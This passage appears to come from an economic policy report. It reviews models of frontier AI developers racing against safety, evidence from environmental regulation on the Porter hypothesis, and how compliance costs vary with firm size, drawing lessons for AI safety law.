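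A firm with more rivals may gain proportionally more by moving resources from safety to speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms doubles its speed, its chance rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a relative increase of a third. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises from 1/10 to 2/11, a relative increase of more than four fifths.

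When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. A rule that binds all firms can therefore leave each of them better off, which gives them a reason to support it besides excluding competitors.

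*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how strong the incentive to race could be. In the model, three equal developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to spend on capability research, which makes models more powerful. Each also spends 5% on safety, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future profits of all three, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

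Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before developers will accept it. If the three decided together, they would accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points. That figure is r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A developer deciding alone requires a reduction of

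N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points.

N is the number of developers, here three. The term N × r appears because each developer bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The other term is the incentive to win the prize, which depends on π, the prize's share of the industry's future value (0.5), and κ, how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning (0.075). A developer deciding alone therefore requires a month's delay to add 33 times as much safety as the three would require if they decided together.

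The following table gives the results of Gan's calculations for several versions of the race.

| Situation | Share of each developer's computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three racing, each required to spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
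| Three developers, one of which slows down alone | 0.06% at that one, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Common speed rule for three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed rule for three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Requiring safety spending helps, but developers respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If they spent the same 25% on safety under a common speed rule, the risk would fall to about 4%. A careful developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would, and it gives up much of its chance at the prize.

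Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among developers, while Gan adds developers without dividing a fixed pool. Both kinds of fragmentation raise risk in these models. In a variant of Gan's model where each new developer brings its own additional danger, developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one developer to five.

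### Dearer computing power and help for careful developers

A safety rule can also act by making computing power more expensive, for example by charging for each unit that developers use. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competing firms that simultaneously buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A higher price leads them to buy less for both purposes. For identical firms, this makes a safe outcome more likely only if

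θ > α ÷ β,

where α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder better performance makes it to keep the system safe.

If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, making computing power more expensive reduces the risk of disaster when θ exceeds 1. At θ = 1.5, a firm that uses four times as much computing power for both purposes lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%. At θ = 0.5, the same increase raises those odds by 41%, so a higher price would make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety scales with computing power than about how performance does.

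In the model, a small subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can stop hurrying.

They also examine subsidies for safety-conscious firms, meaning those that believe safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually improves overall safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it. They find a similar pattern when firms differ in productivity, and explain that subsidies which bring rivals level tempt them to cut corners. A rule that shifts profits towards a slightly more careful developer could therefore make the industry less safe, though the model covers subsidies and not rules of that kind.

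### When a barrier to entry makes a race safer

If developers race more safely when there are fewer of them, a barrier to entry improves safety but reduces competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept this implication and find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. Consolidation, the outcome critics of regulation most fear, would then be one way regulation reduces risk.

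However, excluding developers seems to be a poor substitute for a common speed rule in Gan's model. Going from three developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69 and keeps all three in the market. Even a common rule that can delay developers by at most 12 months lowers the probability more than removing one developer does. Exclusion matches the common rule only when a single developer remains, because the formula for the required reduction in danger then simplifies to r. Customers would then face a monopoly. Gan's model has no prices, but in the previous section's example, losing one of three sellers raised the price by about 12%.

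The safety benefit also depends on whom the barrier keeps out. In Gan's model, all developers are equally advanced, so each new one competes at the frontier. Excluding a startup that is years behind would do much less to slow the leaders, and a domestic barrier wouldn't stop foreign developers. Excluding a careful entrant could even do harm. According to UChicago News, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors implies that a public project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Gan is less optimistic about how rivals respond to restraint. When one developer slows down, the others do too if the prize is large compared with what they would earn without it, but if the prize is smaller, a slight slowdown can make them speed up.

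Better information might slow a race without keeping new developers out of the market. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace the common rule sets. In practice, developers publish late, keep some research private, and can't keep published findings from foreign rivals.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, fear of disaster can hold both back without any regulation, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can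 temporarily hide their newest capabilities, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The same economists' other model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats a decision to stop development as permanent. Each firm watches whether its rival has stopped. If firms see this immediately and trust each other to act rationally, they stop by the time further progress would raise a firm's profits at a slower rate than it adds danger. This argument extends to more than two firms, so the number of competitors matters less when everyone can see what the others are doing. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Learning faster doesn't always help, though, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

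A rule requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore achieve some of what a speed limit would. It could also keep entrants out if disclosure were expensive, but neither model includes that cost.

### What the results depend on

Gan's percentages are illustrative and don't estimate any actual company's risk. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If the probability is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 12%, developers don't race that hard, however strong the contest is. A common rule is still safer than a race under these changes, but how much safer depends on the numbers chosen.

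In other cases, the direction of the effect depends on the assumptions. A weak rule on specialists lowers safety if they add a fixed amount of safety work, and does nothing if they add only enough to reach a target. More expensive computing power helps or harms depending on θ. Researchers could investigate both points, for example by comparing how much testing specialists do when they build on safer and less safe models.

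The models also treat market entry and the race between developers separately, although a regulator has to consider them together. Tsoy and Jagadeesan and colleagues allow companies to enter or leave the market but don't include a race towards a dangerous milestone. Gan, Jensen and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh include such a race but take the number of developers as given. None of these five models can therefore show how many entrants a particular testing requirement would exclude, or how much safer the race would be without them.

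## Statistical studies of environmental regulation

Studies of environmental regulation can use observed data, unlike models of AI competition, which rely on assumed numbers. Governments have limited industrial pollution since the 1970s, and economists have tested Porter's claims for about three decades. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* covers 1,035 publications on the subject. Most tests support the weak hypothesis, that regulation leads firms to innovate more in cleaner technology. There is much less support for the strong hypothesis, that this innovation more than pays for itself, and the results on flexible rules conflict.

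### How researchers test the hypotheses

Every test requires measuring how strict the rules are and how firms responded. For the weak hypothesis, the response is usually research spending or patents. For the strong one, it is profit, exports or productivity, meaning how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials. Testing the narrow hypothesis also requires comparing different kinds of rule.

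The strictness of environmental regulation is hard to measure. Many studies measure it by firms' spending on pollution control, but *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) points out that surveys of this spending differ between countries and omit firms that closed because of the rules. Ambec and colleagues add that a factory may spend a lot simply because it is old.

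The effect of regulation is also difficult to isolate. If strictly regulated industries do more research, the rules may be the reason, or the difference may arise because governments go easy on industries they want to protect, such as exporters. Some studies therefore compare similar firms on either side of a legal boundary. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, counties with poor air quality face much stricter rules than others. A county's air quality depends heavily on wind and rain, which are unlikely to affect its factories' performance in other ways.

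### Innovation after regulation

In an early study, Jaffe and Palmer examined US manufacturing industries from 1973 to 1991. Ambec and colleagues report that a 1% rise in an industry's pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15% rise in its research spending, but with no significant change in its patents. Patents may not have changed significantly because Jaffe and Palmer counted patents of every kind. Several later studies counted only environmental patents and found an increase. Still, an industry can spend more on research without inventing more, so AI developers' safety budgets alone would not show whether they were inventing more.

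*Environmental Regulation and Competitiveness* (Rubashkina, Galeotti and Verdolini, 2014) studied European manufacturing from 1997 to 2009, using pollution-control spending to measure how strict regulation was. This spending depends partly on how well an industry is doing, so the study used an instrumental variable, one that affects the spending but has no other connection to innovation. Stricter regulation led to more patents overall, so firms had not merely switched from other inventions to green ones. Productivity did not change measurably, which leaves the strong hypothesis undecided.

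The EU's carbon market allows a more convincing test. Since 2005, it has required about 12,000 large power stations and factories to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller plants are exempt, so a company with one large plant is regulated, while a company of the same total size with several small plants is not. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) matched 3,428 regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and compared how their patenting changed. For example, if low-carbon patents rose from 100 to 150 at the regulated firms and from 100 to 120 at their matches, the estimated effect of the market would be 30 extra patents.

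The market raised low-carbon patenting by an estimated 36.2% among the matched firms, or 9.1% across all 5,500 regulated firms in the data. Patenting of other technologies rose very slightly. However, regulated firms hold such a small share of patents that the market added less than 1% to Europe's low-carbon total. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also examined 12,000 likely suppliers and buyers of the technology and found no convincing effect on them, so the market seems to have had almost no influence beyond the firms it covered. Permits averaged only about €10 until 2009, and a tighter limit on emissions might have had a larger effect.

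*Adopt or Innovate* (Calel 2020) made a similar comparison among about 900 firms in Britain with plants near the size thresholds. Low-carbon patents and research spending both rose by roughly 20–30% among the regulated firms. Few firms do this kind of research, so the estimates are imprecise and some versions of the calculation gave much smaller effects. Calel describes the estimates as "more suggestive than definitive".

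Older permit markets had a different result. When the US introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995, power companies installed existing filters, called scrubbers, or bought low-sulphur coal, and patents for sulphur-control technology fell. Calel suggests that earlier regulation had already produced the equipment companies needed, whereas carbon was a newer concern and required new technology. If so, a rule leads to invention mainly when firms can't comply using methods they can already buy. AI safety resembles carbon in this respect, because no one sells a reliable way to prevent loss of control. But if a law only requires standard tests, developers can comply without inventing anything.

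Regulation can also move research from one subject to another. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that stricter rules led US paper mills to innovate more in pollution control and less in raising productivity. Almost all the added research on clean cars displaced research on combustion engines. The studies of the carbon market found no such displacement, but where it occurs, it seems to be larger at small firms that have difficulty borrowing. An AI developer might likewise shift resources from capability research to safety research. In the racing models of the previous section, that shift would make everyone safer, but a startup that made it could fall further behind.

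### Productivity and profits

Lanoie and colleagues used a survey of more than 4,000 businesses in seven industrialised countries to test both whether regulation increases environmental innovation and whether that innovation improves business performance. They measured regulation by how severe managers perceived it to be. More severe regulation increased innovation, and the innovation improved performance, but regulation also lowered performance directly, and by more than the innovation raised it. Ambec and colleagues conclude that regulation is costly, though less costly than its direct expense suggests. One weakness is that managers of struggling businesses may perceive the same rules as harsher than other managers do.

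Most other studies relate regulation to performance without examining the innovation in between. The following table gives examples from the reviews by Ambec and colleagues and by Dechezleprêtre and Sato.

| Firms studied | Measure of regulation | Effect of stricter regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US factories, 1972–1993 (1.2 million observations) | Location in a county with strict air rules | Productivity of polluting plants 4.8% lower, with almost all of the fall in the first year |
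| 116 US paper mills, 1979–1990 | Pollution-control costs | Lower productivity |
| Los Angeles oil refineries, 1979–1992 | Stricter local air rules than elsewhere in the US | Lower productivity at first, higher after a few years |
| 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, 1985–1994 | Investment in pollution-control equipment | Lower productivity in the first year, then gains that more than made up for it by the fourth |
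| Mexican food processors | Frequency of inspections | Higher productivity but lower profits |
| 73 US chemical firms, 1995–2001 | Limits on wastewater | Lower profits relative to sales |

Timing explains some of the disagreement. New processes can take years to pay off, so a study that compares strictness with productivity in the same year will include the cost and miss the return. The choice of outcome matters too, as the Mexican result shows. Even the same researchers can reach different conclusions. Dylan Rassier and Dietrich Earnhart, who carried out the study of chemical firms, later found that actual profits fitted the strong hypothesis, although investors had expected the opposite, according to *The effects of environmental innovations on labor productivity* (Piekkola and Rahko, 2024).

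Dechezleprêtre and Sato found no evidence that environmental regulation makes firms more competitive by prompting them to innovate, but they found that any loss of competitiveness was usually small. This may be because compliance was cheap. In 2005 the average US manufacturing plant spent 0.4% of its revenue on compliance, and plants in the most polluting industries spent about 1%. These results are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a rule that would cost a new AI developer 10% of its revenue.

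### Why countries can gain when firms lose

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more likely in studies of countries, states or regions than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong hypothesis, on the view that strict but flexible rules make a whole country more competitive over time.

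Recent country studies have had similar results. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) examined members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of which are rich, from 1990 to 2020 and found that stricter regulation increased both innovation and exports. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research investment in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

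However, a country's average productivity can also rise because weak firms close. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, one making 10 units per worker and the other 4, for an average of 7. A rule makes both 5% less productive, so they make 9.5 and 3.8 units. If the second firm closes and its workers move to the first, the industry's average rises to 9.5, even though the rule made both firms less productive and the survivor has lost its only competitor.

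The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a study of industries in 17 countries and individual firms in 11. In the most technologically advanced industries, stricter environmental policy was associated with a short-term rise in productivity growth, and no industry suffered a decline. Among individual firms, only the most productive fifth gained, while the least productive half lost. The least productive firms also seemed less likely to survive. The OECD attributes the difference between the industry and firm results to firms entering and leaving the market.

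Higher national productivity is therefore compatible with the outcome that critics of AI regulation fear, but doesn't prove it. The closures may make room for better new firms, and the least productive firms aren't necessarily the newest or the least careful. The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which draws on a decade of research, found small overall effects on employment, investment, trade and productivity, though some firms gained and others lost.

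### Flexible and prescriptive rules

Economists usually expect taxes and tradable permits to encourage more innovation than fixed standards, because a firm that pays for every tonne it emits saves money with each further cut, while a firm that has met a standard has no reason to cut more. Ambec and colleagues give the example of US power companies burning high-sulphur coal, which had no incentive to remove more than 90% of the sulphur under the rules that came before sulphur permits.

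The evidence partly contradicts this expectation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that patenting collapsed when tradable permits replaced traditional regulation of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in the US. David Popp found that scrubbers removed more sulphur and cost less to run under the new system, so some of the remaining inventions may have been more useful. But Calel notes that newly installed scrubbers became less efficient after a surge of installations in the mid-1990s.

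Reviews of the literature don't settle the matter. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers on green innovation and concluded that the narrow hypothesis holds. It also found that "command and control" regulation, which sets legal standards or prescribes methods, had the most consistent and effective influence on innovation. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the narrow hypothesis requires flexible rules to do better than prescriptive ones.

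*Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed 84 highly cited papers published from 2016 to 2022. Researchers had tested the narrow hypothesis least often. They confirmed the weak hypothesis more often than the strong and narrow ones, which they rejected much more often. Counting papers this way gives small and large studies equal weight, and highly cited papers may not be typical. The OECD summary is more favourable to flexible rules because taxes and permits harmed firms' productivity less than other policies did, but that result does not cover innovation.

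Much of this research compares taxes with command-and-control regulation. That comparison is a poor fit for AI, because a tax on AI risk would need a unit of risk, and there isn't one. Lawmakers are more likely to choose between standards that set a result and standards that prescribe a method, which studies often group together as command and control. Lanoie and colleagues separated the two in a survey and found more innovation under standards that set a result. This is the most relevant evidence for AI, but it relies on managers' answers about their own factories.

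### Publication bias

If journals prefer papers with clear results, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines existing studies, will exaggerate the effect. A rule of thumb in economics is that this bias doubles the average published effect. Researchers often check for it by comparing small studies with large ones. If small studies are published only when their results are striking, they will show bigger effects on average.

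Studies of productivity roughly fit that pattern, but the exaggerated effect is harm from regulation, not the benefit Porter predicted. An early study of 56 US electric utilities found that sulphur rules had cut productivity growth by more than 40%, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that most of the early studies used small samples. The much larger study of US factories found productivity only 4.8% lower. The first figure is a share of growth and the second a change in level, so comparing them is only a rough check. Cohen and Tubb also found so many insignificant results that journals can't have been rejecting all of them.

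The weak hypothesis is more vulnerable because most published tests support it, but halving the average effect would still leave it positive. The carbon market evidence also has the advantage that size thresholds, not researchers, determined which firms the rules covered.

### New firms and existing firms

Some of the environmental research measures entry, and it mostly supports the critics of regulation. In one study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe, the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act had no effect on the running costs of cement plants, but their rigorous certification and testing requirements raised the cost of building a new plant by $5 million to $10 million. That added cost is much like the fixed compliance cost that kept the newcomer out in the earlier worked example.

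Other studies found similar effects on where firms build. In New York State, counties with strict air rules attracted almost 63% fewer relocating plants between 1980 and 1990 than other counties. Some of these plants presumably avoided the rules by moving to a neighbouring county, but an AI developer can't avoid a law by moving if it covers everyone who sells in the country. Another US study found that factories in strictly regulated counties were less likely to close than factories elsewhere, although they grew more slowly. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that strict rules for new plants may have given existing ones some monopoly power.

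Treating new plants more strictly than old ones probably contributed to the problem. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of 44 US electric utilities in which air pollution rules led companies to keep old equipment for longer. They say this isn't surprising, because US rules were stricter for new sources. An AI law that required tests only for newly released models would similarly favour developers whose models were already on sale.

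### Careful firms and careless firms

Hardly any of these studies compare clean firms with dirty competitors. Dechezleprêtre and Sato define effects on competitiveness as the result of differences in regulation, so they count none when two competitors face the same rules. Yet in the earlier worked example, a safety requirement that applied to every company almost doubled the careful incumbent's profit. Most of the research was not designed to detect such a gain.

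The closest evidence comes from a US rule that made companies publish their releases of toxic chemicals. According to Ambec and colleagues, companies on average lost market value on the day the first figures appeared. Those whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most, and cutting emissions raised the value of companies' intangible assets, such as their reputation. Disclosure therefore seems to have increased both the financial penalty for carelessness and the reward for improvement. The results don't show whether companies that were clean from the start gained at their rivals' expense. Simply comparing the profits of clean and dirty companies wouldn't show this either, because a profitable company can more easily afford to be clean.

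Piekkola and Rahko used four surveys of Finnish firms between 2004 and 2014 to compare voluntary environmental innovations with those that firms made because of regulation. The innovations prompted by regulation raised productivity, apparently after a delay. Small firms made fewer voluntary innovations but benefited no less from the ones prompted by regulation. About 40% of the firms were in services, which makes the sample more relevant to AI than most. However, the study estimates only the benefit of innovating in response to a rule, which excludes the costs to firms that complied without innovating. It also does not show whether voluntary innovators gained an advantage over their rivals when a rule was introduced.

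Studies that compare whole industries or countries have produced conflicting results about who benefits. As Fabrizi and colleagues explain, the researchers who studied Quebec expected the dirtiest industries to gain most, since those industries had the most waste to eliminate, but found gains only in the less polluting ones. In their own study, Fabrizi and colleagues found that regulation increased exports more in countries with more pollution. Neither result shows how a careful firm would fare against a careless one in the same market.

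### Applying the results to AI

The weak hypothesis is the most likely to hold for AI, but whether it does depends on what a law measures. Inspectors can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, so a method that reduces the reading usually reduces the pollution. AI safety has no comparable unit, so a testing rule would give developers a reason to invent better ways of passing the test, which might not make their models safer. Researchers would also find safety innovation harder to count than low-carbon innovation. The European Patent Office labels low-carbon patents, but AI developers publish much of their safety research as papers or keep it to themselves.

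The strong hypothesis has little support even for pollution regulation, and it is less likely to hold for AI, where safety work saves the developer little. Piekkola and Rahko cite a German study in which environmental innovations that only reduced pollution did not improve profits, and most work on preventing misuse or loss of control resembles those innovations. Delay is another obstacle, because the Quebec industries needed about three years to recover their first-year loss, and an AI developer may have replaced its leading model several times by then.

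AI laws will also be much harder to study than environmental ones. About 900 firms were too few for a precise estimate in Britain, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. A law that covers all of them leaves no unregulated group for comparison, and a law with a size threshold will have few companies just above and below it to compare. Dechezleprêtre and Sato recommend building data collection into policies from the start. For AI, this would mean recording each developer's safety spending, staff and test results before a law takes effect, because it would be hard to tell afterwards which developers were already careful.

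## Compliance costs measured by firm size

In the earlier worked example, a fixed compliance cost of 100 kept the newcomer out and a cost of 50 did not, so the effect of a real rule depends on what compliance costs firms of different sizes. Studies based on payroll and factory records often find that small firms pay proportionally less than large ones, mainly because many rules exempt them. The common view is that small firms always pay proportionally more, and some evidence points that way. *Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2023) cites an estimate by the economists Crain and Crain that compliance cost $11,724 per employee at US firms with fewer than 50 workers and $9,083 at firms with more than 100.

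### The share of wages spent on compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measure compliance by what employees do at work. They searched descriptions of 19,636 job tasks in a US government database for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", then removed false matches by hand, such as "codes" that meant computer programming. From the remaining 829 tasks, they estimated how much of each occupation's time is spent obeying government rules. On their most cautious measure, the figure is 34.3% for compliance officers, the highest of any occupation. They then applied the estimates to wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014.

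Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year in wages, including $70,000 to a compliance officer, the only employee who does regulatory work. Its compliance spending is 34.3% of $70,000, or about $24,000, which is 2.4% of its wage bill.

The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the cautious measure and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax paperwork. The measure also moved as expected when the law changed. It rose at credit card companies after a 2009 law restricted their fees. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after Congress relaxed environmental rules in 2005 and rose again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

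The share of wages spent on compliance is highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it is 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25% above that of the smallest. This inverted U persists when Trebbi and colleagues compare firms in the same industry and state, though it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities. They also used 14 million job advertisements to check whether small firms' compliance work was hidden in other jobs. For the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large ones.

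Trebbi and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Fixed costs** help to explain why the share falls above 500 employees. A large firm can hire specialists who do the work more efficiently, and the part of compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.
- **Lighter rules for small firms** help to explain why the share rises up to that point, since many requirements apply only above a certain size.
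- **Uneven enforcement** could have had the same effect, if small firms complied less because inspectors rarely visited them. Trebbi and colleagues separated tasks that respond to changes in the rules from tasks that respond to changes in agencies' enforcement staff. The rule-sensitive tasks account for 97% of the gap between the smallest and mid-sized firms, so enforcement seems to matter little.

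In the Fortune commentary *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses*, Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024) compare compliance costs to a hump that companies must climb as they grow. An AI law that exempts small developers would probably create a similar hump. A new developer would pay nothing at first, and a large incumbent could spread the cost over its sales. The heaviest burden would fall on developers that had just outgrown the exemption, which are also the most likely to challenge the incumbents.

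The study covers only existing firms, so if compliance costs stopped a hundred start-ups from opening, the average would not change because they would have no wage bills. The measure also doesn't separate the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which a new firm must pay and an old one has already paid. It also omits outside lawyers and accountants. In industry surveys, these make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a start-up without its own lawyers may rely on them more. A rule with high compliance costs isn't necessarily wasteful. Bombardini, Trebbi and Zhang (2024), in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Regulation*, observe that economists have made much more progress in measuring firms' compliance costs than in measuring benefits to society.

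### Pollution control and company accounts

The relationship between firm size and compliance costs can differ greatly from rule to rule. *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) uses more than 320,000 annual records from US factories between 1974 and 2005. After controlling for industry, state and year, it finds that plants with at least 1,000 employees spent $1.92 to $5.49 more on pollution control per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50. The range is wide because 51% of the smallest plants reported no such spending, compared with 5% of the largest. The lower figure accepts these zeros as accurate, while the higher one treats them as missing data.

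Becker and co-authors conclude that lighter rules or lighter enforcement for small plants outweigh any economies of scale. They reject the claim in an earlier study by Crain and Crain that environmental rules cost small businesses almost five times as much per employee as large ones. But they warn that their results describe only plants already in operation. Rules are sometimes stricter for new facilities, and expensive equipment may deter small newcomers, as the added cost of building a cement plant probably did.

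The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, fits the common view better. It requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and requires many of the companies to have an outside auditor check that assessment. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces 2006 figures from the Government Accountability Office showing that audit fees were 1.14% of revenue at companies with a market value of up to $75 million and 0.13% at those worth more than $1 billion. These fees include ordinary auditing as well as the work the act added.

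More recent figures in GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) show that the burden is uneven because compliance costs rise more slowly than revenue. In a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Congress has exempted many smaller and newer companies from the outside audit. In a sample of 98 companies that lost the exemption, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it.

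An exempt company can still pay for the audit, and since 2020 it has been able to show this by ticking a box in its annual report. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that voluntary compliance would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, though another said it might not affect the rating. A similar arrangement for AI would let an entrant show that it is careful without forcing every small developer to pay for an audit.

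Safety testing probably resembles auditing more than pollution control. A factory that doubles its output usually has more waste to treat, but a developer whose customers double doesn't have to test its model twice. Without an exemption, the cost of testing should fall most heavily on small developers.

### French firms just below 50 employees

Exemptions can also discourage growth. In France, many employment duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Official data show an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold.

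Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, large firms also lost, and small firms gained the most. A size threshold can therefore harm the economy without protecting its largest firms.

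*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms generally innovate more when demand grows in their export markets, but that those just below the 50-employee threshold responded much less. The paper uses a model of the whole economy to estimate that the duties reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of this loss comes from existing firms innovating less, not from fewer firms entering.

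The loss occurred only in minor inventions. A small improvement might take a firm just past 50 employees, where the new duties cancel most of its gain, while a firm with a major invention can expect to grow far beyond the threshold. By analogy, a computing threshold might deter a developer from training a model slightly above it but have little effect on one planning a model ten times as large.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues dispute how much the threshold limits growth. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), they found that many firms understate their workforce to avoid the duties. According to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, the peak at 49 employees appears in the tax data that employers fill in, but not in worker counts from social security records. If firms lied about their size instead of staying small,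 the duties cost the economy less than estimated, and many employees never got the protections they were legally owed. An AI law that relied on developers to report their own computing power would create the same incentive to under-report.

### Projected costs for general-purpose AI models

The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* in December 2023, shortly before the EU finished negotiating the Act. The analysis estimated the cost of Article 28b in the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion. The article would have required developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks with the help of independent experts, document their models and maintain a quality management system (written procedures for checking their own work). The projected cost was 1.34% of total investment for a model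 trained with 10²⁴ operations and 0.07% for one trained with 10²⁶.

The 1.34% figure comes from the following items.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal evaluation | Three operations and legal staff at €200,000 a year and two researchers at €424,906, all for three months | €362,453 |
| External evaluation | Ten days of expert time at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in fees and a month's work by 1.5 of the developer's staff, with a 10% chance of having to repeat it all | €101,162 |
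| Documentation and quality management system | The same for models of every size | €360,000 |
| Total | | €823,615 |

The Future Society estimated the investment in such a model at €60.7 million, of which €41.4 million is a year's wages and the rest is hardware and electricity. Compliance adds €823,615, or 1.34% of the resulting €61.5 million total.

For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the same method gives a compliance cost of about €1.41 million and an investment of €1,993 million. Investment is 33 times as large, but compliance costs only 72% more. The projection therefore supports both sides of the dispute, because compliance is cheap compared with frontier development but most of its cost is fixed.

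The result for smaller models also depends on an incumbent's payroll, because The Future Society derived the €41.4 million from OpenAI's 2022 staff spending. A new developer with a tenth of that wage bill would invest about €23.4 million, and compliance would make up 3.4% of its total. That share is still modest, but nearly 50 times the share for the largest model.

The projection can't show whether the rule would reward careful developers. It assumes that every affected company already has a red team (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and counts only the additional work. A developer without a red team would have to build one, and the projection omits that cost.

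Some of the inputs are out of date. The final AI Act replaced Article 28b with different duties. In 2023, no company had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and the hardware costs are based on Nvidia's A100 chips, which newer chips have since surpassed. Frontier training has become more expensive, which lowers the share spent on compliance. But testing more capable models may take longer than The Future Society assumed.

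The omissions, such as delay, are probably more important. A developer at the smaller scale spends about €3.4 million a month on wages alone. If it has to delay the release by a month for the external evaluation, it pays four times as much in wages during the wait as it does for all the compliance work. Its staff could work on something else that month, but a start-up with only one product would have little to sell.

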